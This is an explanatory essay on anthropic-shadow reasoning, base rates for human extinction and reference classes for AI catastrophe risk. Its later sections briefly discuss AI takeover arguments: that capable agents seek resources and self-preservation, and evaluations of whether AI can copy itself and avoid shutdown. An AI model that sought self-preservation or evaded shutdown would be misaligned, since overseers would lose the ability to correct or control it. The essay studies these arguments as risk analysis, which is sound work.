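In the first comparison, life has a 91 per cent chance of surviving the period if P is 0.1 and a 55 per cent chance if P is 0.5, so survival favours the lower rate by 1.65 to 1. Among survivors, 98.9 per cent would find a quiet record at the lower rate and 90.9 per cent at the higher one, a ratio of only 1.09. The product of the two ratios is 1.8, the same as the ratio of a 90 per cent chance of tails to a 50 per cent chance. Using only the 1.09 ratio ignores most of the evidence.

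In the second comparison, the two pieces of evidence favour different rates. One eruption in eleven periods is exactly the frequency the model predicts survivors will find when P is 0.5, and that frequency alone favours the higher rate by nearly 4 to 1. But surviving for eleven periods was about 281 times as likely at the lower rate, so the combined evidence favours the lower rate by 72 to 1.

The 5.5 compares a known chance of eruption with what survivors will typically find, but Jack knows what he has found and wants to know the chance. Thomas calls confusing the two questions a form of base-rate neglect, like seeing a negative test result and forgetting how common the disease was to begin with. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, defends the shadow with a simulation of 100,000 worlds exposed to disasters of various sizes.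 If a programmer fixes the rate of disaster and looks only at the surviving worlds, their histories will indeed be unusually quiet. To find out what the survivors should believe, the programmer would have to vary the rate and count how many survivors each rate leaves with the same history.

The remaining worry is that Jack could not have observed the alternative. Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she can treat Earth's history as ordinary evidence. If Jack and Jill share everything they know about that history, the only remaining difference is that each knows which of the two they are. Thomas sees no reason for this to change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

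His argument relies on one disputed assumption, that Jill should match her beliefs to the known chances as Jacob does with his coin. Some theories instead apply the chances in an imaginary state where people don't know who they are. On these theories, learning that one is Jill can shift the probabilities, because a catastrophe changes how many people ever live. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on such a bizarre starting point, but he accepts that others will disagree.

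### Can anyone be surprised to exist?

Toby Crisford had made much the same argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. In his version, a catastrophe may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who see a blue sky will usually have had fewer catastrophes than average, but they learn nothing about the risk from the colour that they couldn't already learn from their records. Anyone defending the anthropic shadow has to explain why being alive is different from seeing a blue sky.

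One possible answer is that people should treat their own existence as certain, because they could never have observed its absence. Survival would then be no evidence, leaving only the second row of the table. Crisford tests this by imagining two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. Someone picks a gun at random, plays Russian roulette and survives. If survival is no evidence, the player has no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But a player who keeps the gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who switches has about 1 chance in 1,000, because switching guarantees one round with the dangerous gun.

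Jonas Moss, who had defended the shadow in the comments, at first thought it obvious that the survivor learns nothing. After considering the bet on a second round, he agreed that it was incoherent to treat existence as certain when learning about the gun but not when deciding what to do next. He was still uncomfortable with pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence. But the survivor doesn't need to have observed it, because a forecaster can assign a probability to an event that would kill the forecaster. Moss's earlier position would make that forecast impossible to test, even when survival was very unlikely.

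Fine-tuning is a harder problem because both sides can appeal to it. Certain physical constants seem to lie within a narrow range that allows life, and some people take this as evidence for many universes, a few of which happen to be suitable. Crisford points out that this reasoning treats the existence of life as something that needs explaining. If existence were never surprising, fine-tuning would not be evidence for anything. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) similarly argues that a selection effect explains why nobody observes a lifeless world, but not why a world with life exists at all.

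A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that a similar selection effect applies to climate. Nobody should conclude from the Earth's mild climate that most planets have one, because people could only have evolved on a planet that suits them. If selection misleads people about how common good conditions are, it could also mislead them about how rare disasters are.

The reply is right about other planets. Ćirković's 2007 paper was mainly about whether the Earth's history is typical of habitable planets, and the Earth's survival is poor evidence about that. But the risk from the next eruption depends on how dangerous this planet is, and a long, quiet history is evidence that the Earth is one of the safer ones, even if most planets are deadly.

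### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

The case is less straightforward if there are a great many planets and they all share the same unknown risk. Some observers would then survive however high the risk was, so the fact that someone survived would be almost no evidence about it. An observer's conclusion about the risk depends on how they reason about being one of those survivors, and philosophers have two main rules for this.

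Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, they also weight possible worlds in proportion to how many observers each contains. Both assumptions require a reference class, the set of observers a person thinks they could have been, but the choice of class matters much less under self-indication.

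An invented example shows where the rules agree. On each planet, a billion people live before some danger, and another billion live after it if their species survives. The danger has either a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and both seem equally likely at the start. Someone who knows they live after the danger should then favour the lower risk by the following odds.

| Rule | One inhabited planet | Very many planets with the same risk |
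|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Self-sampling from everyone | 9 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 |
| Self-sampling only from people who live after the danger | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

With one planet, both rules give the ordinary answer, because the chance of survival is 90 per cent at the lower risk and 10 per cent at the higher one. With many planets, self-sampling from everyone weakens the evidence. At the higher risk, 1 in 11 observers lives after the danger, compared with 9 in 19 at the lower risk, a ratio of 5.2. The evidence disappears only if the observer also excludes everyone who lived before the danger.

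Crisford reaches the same conclusion from a more general formula. The shadow appears in full only if there are very many inhabited planets and the reference class contains only observers at the "same" point in history. He doubts that anyone can define this point for aliens, who might count from the formation of their planet, the origin of life or the first use of language. He thinks the weaker effect in the middle row is the doomsday argument. That argument holds that people alive now are unlikely to be among the very first of an enormous number of humans, so the future is probably short.

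How to choose the reference class remains an open question. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that conditions on all of a person's evidence, and argue that its conclusions don't depend on the class as long as it is large enough. If they are right, the very narrow class that the anthropic shadow argument depends on is hard to justify. But nobody has found a rule that everyone accepts, and self-sampling and self-indication both have strange consequences. Self-indication, for instance, favours a crowded universe over a nearly empty one before we consider any astronomical evidence.

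### What defenders of the shadow can keep

The most detailed defence of the anthropic shadow is Alexey Turchin's *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022). Turchin accepts that self-indication is a strong argument against extreme versions, such as one in which vacuum decay occurs every 10,000 years. He thinks weaker versions still hold, and that they may lead people to underestimate some natural risks by a factor of ten.

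One of his reasons is that any habitable planet may come with some danger. Comets may have brought water to the Earth, and an asteroid impact cleared the way for mammals by killing the dinosaurs. If intelligent life needs a planetary system with many asteroids, observers can't be more likely to find themselves in a system without asteroids.

His other main reason is that lucky planets may outnumber safe ones. Suppose 10,000 planets each have a 1 per cent chance of surviving to produce a civilisation, while ten others are certain to produce one. About 100 civilisations will then arise on dangerous planets and ten on safe ones, so a typical civilisation will owe its existence to luck.

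This is possible, but it doesn't require an anthropic shadow. Dangerous planets were 1,000 times as common at the start, and safe ones are only 100 times as likely to survive, so the odds are 10 to 1 that the planet is dangerous. Jill on Mars would reach the same answer from the same starting numbers. Turchin gives a reason for a pessimistic prior, but someone with different views about planets could start from a more optimistic one. He concedes that there are no data on how many planets of each type exist, although he cites simulations of planetary climates in which chance often decided whether a planet stayed habitable.

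Turchin is more worried about what he calls anthropic fragility than about natural catastrophes themselves. Even with a strong anthropic shadow, the Earth would have a long natural future. If some catastrophe sterilised half of all such planets every 100 million years, the risk in the next century would still be less than one in a million. But a planet that had escaped by luck might be close to a threshold, like an overinflated balloon, and a small human disturbance could then set off the catastrophe. His chief example is runaway global warming.

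The balloon comparison only works if the danger builds up over time. A reader replying to *A Pin and a Balloon* on LessWrong gives the example of a tank that survived a dozen battles because every shell happened to miss. The tank was lucky, but it is no more fragile than before. Climate scientists would have to determine whether the climate is more like the balloon or the tank. People could have good reasons to avoid unprecedented disturbances even if there were no anthropic shadow.

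### How low the natural risk of extinction is

The best-known attempt to use humanity's survival as evidence allows for a possible anthropic shadow. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated an upper limit on the combined risk from all natural causes, including unknown ones. They assumed a constant extinction rate of μ per year, so that the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). They then asked which rates would make humanity's survival to date very improbable.

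The answer depends on when humanity began. Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, and a more primitive-looking find from Morocco is about 315,000 years old. The genus *Homo*, which also includes Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*, goes back about 2 million years. The middle column below gives the annual extinction risk at which humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long. The last column gives the risk at which that chance would have been one in a million.

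| Starting point | Annual risk is probably below | Annual risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossils, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The first row puts the upper limit on natural risk at about 0.1 per cent per century, or 0.7 per cent on the stricter threshold. The surgeons' rule of three gives a similar upper limit of 1 in 67,000 per year, or about 0.15 per cent per century. The bottom row needs more caution because the survival of a genus shows only that at least one of its species survived, and *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals died out.

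Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether an observation selection effect could have misled them. Early humans may have needed language, writing or science before they could study their past, and a species that takes a long time to develop these will always find that it has already survived for a long time. The researchers tried four models of this delay.

In the simplest model, the ability to observe appears by chance at a constant rate. Even if this ability usually took far longer to appear than humanity has existed, the limits in the table's first row would rise by less than a factor of two. The rise is this small because a high risk of extinction also makes the surviving observers appear earlier. If humans typically died out within 1,000 years but typically needed a million years to become observers, nearly all of the few who succeeded would do so after about 1,000 years. Humanity's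 actual history is much longer than that.

The bias is severe only if early observers are almost impossible. Suppose that becoming an observer takes exactly 200,000 years. Every observer will then find at least 200,000 years of survival, even if the annual extinction risk is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of lasting that long is below 1 in 200 million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it would be very overconfident to call early observers less likely than that. They point out that symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe about 45,000 years ago, but appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years earlier.

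Turchin objects that they count too many people as observers. He would count only people who can understand the anthropic shadow, a group that has existed for only about 50 years. Thomas objects instead that no correction was needed, even in the model with a fixed delay. He argues that if humans needed 200,000 years to develop science, their survival through those years is itself evidence that the risk was low. On his view, the first row of the table needs no change. Turchin's definition would make that row much less secure, but it is hard to see why it should exclude people who can date fossils and count the years but have never heard of the anthropic shadow.

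The other evidence also suggests that the limits are about right, and much of it doesn't depend on human survival:

- Fossils suggest that mammal species typically die out at a rate of less than two per million species per year.
- Human-like species have a median recorded span of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossils.
- Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike about once every 6 million years.
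- There have been 18 mass extinctions in the last 541 million years, or one every 30 million years.

Supervolcanoes are the one apparent exception. By a recent estimate, they erupt about once every 17,000 years, which is more often than the limit of 1 in 87,000 in the table's first row, though slightly less often than the more cautious limit of 1 in 14,000. But most eruptions of this size probably don't threaten the whole species. Human communities in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the last 2 million years, 74,000 years ago, and most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

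### Why the limits don't cover new technologies

Humanity survived for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, so that survival is not evidence about how dangerous they are. A long survival record can limit estimates only of risks that have stayed the same or fallen over that time. Alexander's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, which draws on an argument by Ord, makes the same distinction. Asteroids strike at random throughout human history, so any particular century is unlikely to see the largest, but new weapons were far more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in a century 184,000 years ago.

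Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without causing human extinction, which by the rule of three rules out only an annual risk above about 3.7 per cent. The corresponding limit for natural causes is about 2,500 times lower because the record is much longer. A five-year-old technology has hardly any record.

The risk may be far below 3.7 per cent, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how easily it could still exceed the risk from natural causes. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, his lower figure still implies a risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

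Natural dangers can also grow. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed in one region. Anyone who claims that natural diseases now carry a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of causing extinction must therefore think that modern conditions have made them at least 14 times as dangerous, and perhaps 870 times. *Extinction of the human species* adds that further breakthroughs will probably allow more devastating weapons, and we can't yet have a record of surviving those.

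### Lists of failed doom predictions

The shadow makes almost no difference to most lists of past panics. Coffee, trains and the Walkman could not have killed everyone, so Q and the overconfidence factor are both close to 1. If railway travel had driven passengers mad, plenty of people would have been left to record it, so "we wouldn't be here otherwise" is not a valid reason to reject these examples.

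Predictions that everyone would die are different. Suppose someone collects twenty of them, all with deadlines that have passed. On the strongest version of the shadow, the list is no evidence about how reliable such predictions are, because anyone alive to read it was certain to find twenty failures. On Thomas's view, it is ordinary evidence. If each prediction had a 10 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all twenty would fail was 12 per cent. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, it was 98 per cent. The list therefore favours the lower figure by about 8 to 1.

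For someone who accepts self-sampling and believes there are many inhabited planets with the same risks, the list's strength as evidence lies between these two extremes. Adopting Turchin's pessimistic prior would not change how strong the evidence is, but a reader who began by thinking extinction likely would still think it fairly likely after seeing the list.

Thomas has the better argument, mainly because nobody has explained why survival should be evidence for the person who keeps the safer gun but not for a species. Even so, 8 to 1 is modest support. Twenty failed predictions can't rule out a 14 per cent risk for each, and that figure assumes the predictions were independent and fairly collected. Many predictions of the world's end also came from readings of scripture. Their failure is good evidence against that way of predicting, but it doesn't show whether a new weapon or machine is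 dangerous.

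## Whether past technologies resemble the one in question

Failed prophecies drawn from scripture count against a warning about a new machine only if both belong in the same reference class. They do if the class is all predictions that everyone will die, but not if it is limited to warnings from people who have studied the machine. The same historical facts can therefore give different base rates, depending on which class is chosen.

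The logician John Venn described the difficulty in the nineteenth century. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An English patient with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so a doctor could quote either figure. Records of English people with tuberculosis would be better, but there are fewer of them, and a group defined narrowly enough to match the patient in every respect would contain only that patient.

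Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that any theory that tells people how evidence should guide their expectations faces some version of the reference class problem, even if it doesn't define probability as frequency. He proposes treating every probability as relative to a stated condition, so there is no single true figure to find. He concedes that people still have to choose which figure to act on.

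### What each class suggests about AI

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for AI that exceeds human abilities. One class is past inventions that seemed threatening, none of which caused human extinction. If there have been n of them, the estimated chance that the next one will is

0.5 / (n + 1)

This formula follows from a standard prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives extra weight to chances near 0 and near 100 per cent. The formula can also be applied to two other classes, weapons of mass destruction and the technological apocalypses the public has expected since the First World War. Ben Landau-Taylor's 2026 essay in Palladium describes eight such apocalypses before AI: war with modern weapons, nuclear blasts, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

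| Class | Members | Outcome counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | Many thousands | Serious defect | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions | 81 | Human extinction | 0.6% |
| Threatening inventions, counted by category | About 7 | Human extinction | 6.3% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 3 (nuclear, biological, chemical) | Human extinction | 12.5% |
| Expected apocalypses | 8 | End of civilisation | 5.6% |
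| More capable species: humans only | 1 | Share of large animal species lost | 50% |
| More capable species: great apes | 8 | Share lost per ape species | 6.25% |
| More capable species: primates | 450 | Share lost per primate species | 0.11% |

Freitas-Groff's estimates imply counts of 81 and 7. Counting inventions by category makes the estimate ten times as high, only because it leaves fewer safe cases. The 12.5 per cent for weapons comes almost entirely from the prior. Three cases without an extinction are compatible with a risk of up to 63 per cent in each case, by the 95 per cent standard behind the surgeons' rule. Consumer products provide far more data, but a high rate of car recalls is weak evidence about extinction risk.

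The outcome of some of the eight apocalypses is also still unknown. For example, nobody has fought a large nuclear war, so we don't know whether one would end civilisation.

The last three rows all rest on one event, the extinction of about half of all species of very large animals as humans spread across the world. Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that has driven a species to extinction, and so divides the human figure by eight. Dividing by the number of primate species instead makes the estimate 56 times lower. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence was therefore not enough, and anyone using the comparison has to say what else humans had and whether AI would have it.

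Averaging the reference classes doesn't remove the difficulty, because the result depends on the type of average. For the risk over fifty years, Freitas-Groff's weighted arithmetic mean is 3.75 per cent, while the weighted geometric mean of the same estimates is 0.03 per cent. A few high estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, and very low ones pull down the geometric mean. Depending on such choices, Freitas-Groff puts the prior chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

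### How a fear spreads and what would do the damage

People who class AI with other expected apocalypses usually do so because the fear spreads in a familiar way. In Landau-Taylor's account, intellectuals begin by describing a process that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then vividly describe this happening within a decade or two, using weaker arguments. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats and find a large audience. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, often even though no one has refuted the original argument.

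The psychologist Amy Orben has described a similar cycle in fears about young people and new media, from radio to social media. The public worries, politicians pass the question to scientists, and the scientists start almost from nothing. Before they have a good answer, a newer technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that instead.

In both accounts the panic can end because people stop paying attention, which is no evidence that the fear was unfounded. Real dangers can go through the same stages. The ozone warning began as a calculation by two chemists, and it too reached the public through journalists and campaigners. Suppose that, among dangers that become famous, 90 per cent of real ones and 95 per cent of imaginary ones follow Landau-Taylor's pattern. A famous imaginary danger is then only about 1.06 times as likely to fit the pattern as a famous real one. A reader of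 Transformer similarly objected that a panic isn't unfounded just because it resembles an older one.

Some social facts are more useful, as Mazur found when he compared scientific sources with others. However, self-interest is a poor guide to whether a complaint is right. Transformer describes the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, as mostly skilled workers who had served seven-year apprenticeships. Protecting their livelihoods gave them an obvious motive to complain, but they were right about their own prospects. Productivity and profits rose for about three decades before workers in general saw much benefit.

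The alternative is to compare mechanisms, asking whether the causes of harm in the old case are present in the new one. Landau-Taylor uses both kinds of comparison against nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause worldwide famine. He says the scientists who modeled it were activists who wanted to frighten world leaders. That may be a reason to check their work, but it isn't evidence of how long smoke would stay in the air.

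Landau-Taylor also says that smoke from the 1991 Gulf War oil fires didn't rise as high as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 reached the stratosphere but cleared faster than expected from the models. Neither case was much like a hundred burning cities, and some climate scientists still expect that a large nuclear war would cause famine. But observations like these can be a good reason to change the estimate, and he says that people should judge each predicted apocalypse on its technical merits.

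The comparison between AI and a more capable species is meant to identify a mechanism that both share. Many arguments for AI risk rest on the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent will seek resources and try to preserve itself, and Freitas-Groff reasons that if so, animals should show this behaviour too. One objection is that humans wiped out other species by hunting them and spreading disease, which an AI might have no reason to do. Freitas-Groff replies that these are particular ways of using an environment without regard for others living there, and that an AI could do so by different means. The resemblance is plausible when described this generally, but the description omits the details that would determine the death toll.

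### Warnings from the people who build the technology

Transformer points out that warnings about AI now come from the companies developing it, which was not true of the printing press. Many people think such warnings deserve extra weight, and the Challenger accident shows why. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's boosters, had designed the system they were worried about. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, recalls that they argued for hours the day before the launch that the seals would be unsafe in the cold.

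NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic space shuttle failure at 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that it was about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. That rate, about 1 in 68, is a little higher than the engineers' estimate and more than 1,000 times the managers' estimate.

Price admits that the link is less direct for AI, because the warnings are about systems that nobody has built yet. The histories of three older technologies illustrate how much this difference matters.

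Physicists who worked on nuclear weapons were right that the explosions would be enormous. In 1950 one of them, Szilárd, also popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb, which might make the whole earth lethally radioactive. Landau-Taylor says that weather would spread the fallout too unevenly for this to happen. Nobody has built such a bomb to test the claim, but Szilárd probably exaggerated this danger, even though he was one of the best-informed people in the world about nuclear weapons.

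The biologists who halted their own recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 knew the techniques better than anyone, but they couldn't tell that the dangers were almost non-existent because nobody had done the experiments that would show it.

Nanotechnology did not even have a prototype. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler, its best-known promoter, warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might consume the living world, a scenario known as grey goo. By about 2005, campaigners expected advanced nanotechnology within ten years and wanted to restrict its development to a single international body. The machines still don't exist, and Drexler later argued that useful nanotechnology wouldn't need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. Grey goo was a bad forecast of what engineers would soon be able to make. Nobody has tested the separate claim that such machines would be dangerous if somebody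 did make them.

Builders' warnings are therefore most valuable when they have test results from a working device, as Boisjoly did. AI developers can test their present systems, so their reports on them deserve a good deal of weight. When they warn that a much more capable successor could kill everyone, they are extrapolating, and are closer to the position of the biologists in 1974.

A builder's motives also affect how strongly a warning counts as evidence. Suppose that builders warn of 60 per cent of real dangers but only 20 per cent of imaginary ones, because frightening the public is bad for business. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 3. But a *Nature* editorial that Price criticises suggested that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies attract investment and weakens the case for regulating them. If that incentive raises the 20 per cent to 50, the ratio falls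 to 1.2. Price thinks the editorial was reckless to dismiss the scientists in this way, since the stakes are so high and some of the field's leading researchers, including Russell, share the concern. A useful check is whether the people giving the warning have sacrificed anything. The biologists gave up experiments they wanted to do, which is hard to explain as advertising.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

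The builders of the atomic bomb had one worry that precedent could not have settled. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Every earlier explosion had left the atmosphere intact, but none had been nearly as hot, so more examples of harmless explosions would not have helped much.

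Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Hans Bethe never believed it and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote a fuller analysis in 1946, the year after the first test.

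They reasoned that burning can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation, so they compared the two rates at different temperatures. Where they lacked measurements, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming nitrogen nuclei react almost whenever they collide. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses always exceed the gains.

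The margin shrank to less than a factor of three at the most extreme temperatures they considered. But reaching those temperatures would have meant heating a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius, which takes the energy of over 1,000 tonnes of fissile material. The first bomb used up little more than one kilogram. In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood reached an even firmer conclusion. They calculated that the oceans could burn only if the water had about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it does and the bomb were some 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested.

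Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. The equations show whether the gains exceed the losses, but a figure like three in a million would have to include the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, which can't be calculated from the equations.

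Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is a general problem with calculations of tiny risks. An expert's figure is really the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so making the calculation more precise without making it more reliable would barely change the total.

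Kent notes that the 1946 analysis mentioned a remote possibility that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Eight years later, weapons designers made a serious mistake by assuming that most of the lithium in a new hydrogen bomb would add nothing to the explosion. The bomb, tested as Castle Bravo, was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

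Even safety arguments based on physics therefore depend on precedent, because estimating how often such arguments are flawed requires a reference class. The analyst could use published physics papers, weapons calculations or safety assessments, and would get a different error rate from each. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* predicts that an assurance like the one CERN scientists gave about their collider, that the risk was proven small, would meet much stronger resistance today. Independent arguments and wide safety margins reduce the doubt about whether a flaw would matter. The atmospheric calculation had a huge margin in the size of the bomb, so a modest error in the reaction rate would not have made the first test dangerous.

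### Whether there is a usable class for extinction by AI

Nobody has an equation for AI like the one that compared heating with radiation. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a usable reference class either. They accept that no class is exactly right, but think the problem is worse in some cases than in others. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20 per cent depending on which past data it uses, which is tolerable. Political events are harder to classify, and extinction by AI is much harder still. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate what a large one would do. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligent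 AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't solve this problem, because it barely shows how well they judge very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it exactly, while the second never gives a figure below 1 per cent and so could overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

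In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, and that its effects will spread over decades as people and institutions adapt. This puts AI in a reference class, although they had earlier argued that extinction from AI has none. The two claims are consistent, because history contains several technologies that spread slowly and none that caused extinction. But their reassurance depends on AI resembling those technologies in the ways that matter, just as the fear of AI often depends on its resembling a new species.

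Freitas-Groff accepts that people can argue over rival reference classes indefinitely, but thinks that even weak base rates limit what someone can reasonably believe. At the very least, they show which comparisons a person has to reject. Suppose someone gives some weight to the great-ape figure of 6.25 per cent and otherwise assumes no risk. To arrive at a risk of 0.12 per cent, they can give that figure a weight of no more than about 2 per cent. No weight on it can produce a risk of 20 per cent, so someone who believes the risk is that high must give 40 per cent weight to the humans-only figure of 50 per cent, or have other evidence. This shows what each person's estimate commits them to, but it doesn't establish who is right, because the weights are judgements too.

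The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on estimates they can't justify to the people affected. Price replies to a similar objection that risk managers often have only rough, contested probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice. He puts the heavier burden on people who want to set the danger aside, because a mistake in that direction would do far more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but a reader of their essay fairly objected that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it may also be too uncertain to support that claim.

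### What the debate between forecasters found

The figures of 0.12 and 20 per cent come from eight weeks of structured debate that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2023 to find out why informed people disagree. Eleven sceptics, nine of them forecasters with outstanding records, debated eleven concerned experts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in 2025.

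The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not the reason for the change. Moving from 0.12 to 20 per cent would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, or 23 decibels, which is far more than a typical list of past panics or ignored dangers can provide.

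Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups' expectations for the near future don't explain much of the gap either. Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together, such as whether evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down. One of the best questions they found would close only about 5 per cent of the gap, on average.

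The sceptics and the concerned group agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental tasks. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They differed greatly over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

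Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to different starting points, which closely resemble different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for other species, as it was for large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

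The study had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and the effective altruism community referred the concerned experts, so other concerned experts might reason differently. Most of the shorter-term questions will have answers by 2030, and one group may prove more accurate. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far people should then trust that group about 2100, since predicting the next few years of AI may or may not resemble predicting extinction.

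## Study designs and calculations that limit the errors

Nobody had compiled a systematic record of past warnings of catastrophe, so neither group of forecasters could look up how often such warnings had come true. But researchers have collected cases on related questions about technology, and have been fairly open about how they found them.

### Abrupt jumps in progress

Some arguments about AI risk depend on whether a technology can improve so suddenly that people have no time to prepare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looks for such jumps in history. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the new record is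 95 years early.

The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

The researchers found candidates through their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, the project offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. The researchers collected measurements for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs, and found jumps in 20 of them. These jumps came from 63 events, ten of which produced a jump that was both large and robust. Those ten included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the SS Great Eastern, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it.

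These ten events can make jumps look common or rare, depending on how the rate is calculated. About 32 per cent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but only 1.4 per cent of new data points were such jumps, and an average trend had one about every thousand years. The yearly rate also depends on how many ancient centuries with poor data the analyst includes.

AI Impacts says it chose trends it thought likely to contain jumps, so its figures are at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Using a biased sample to set a bound is sensible when the direction of the bias is known. The true rate could still be higher than this bound, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

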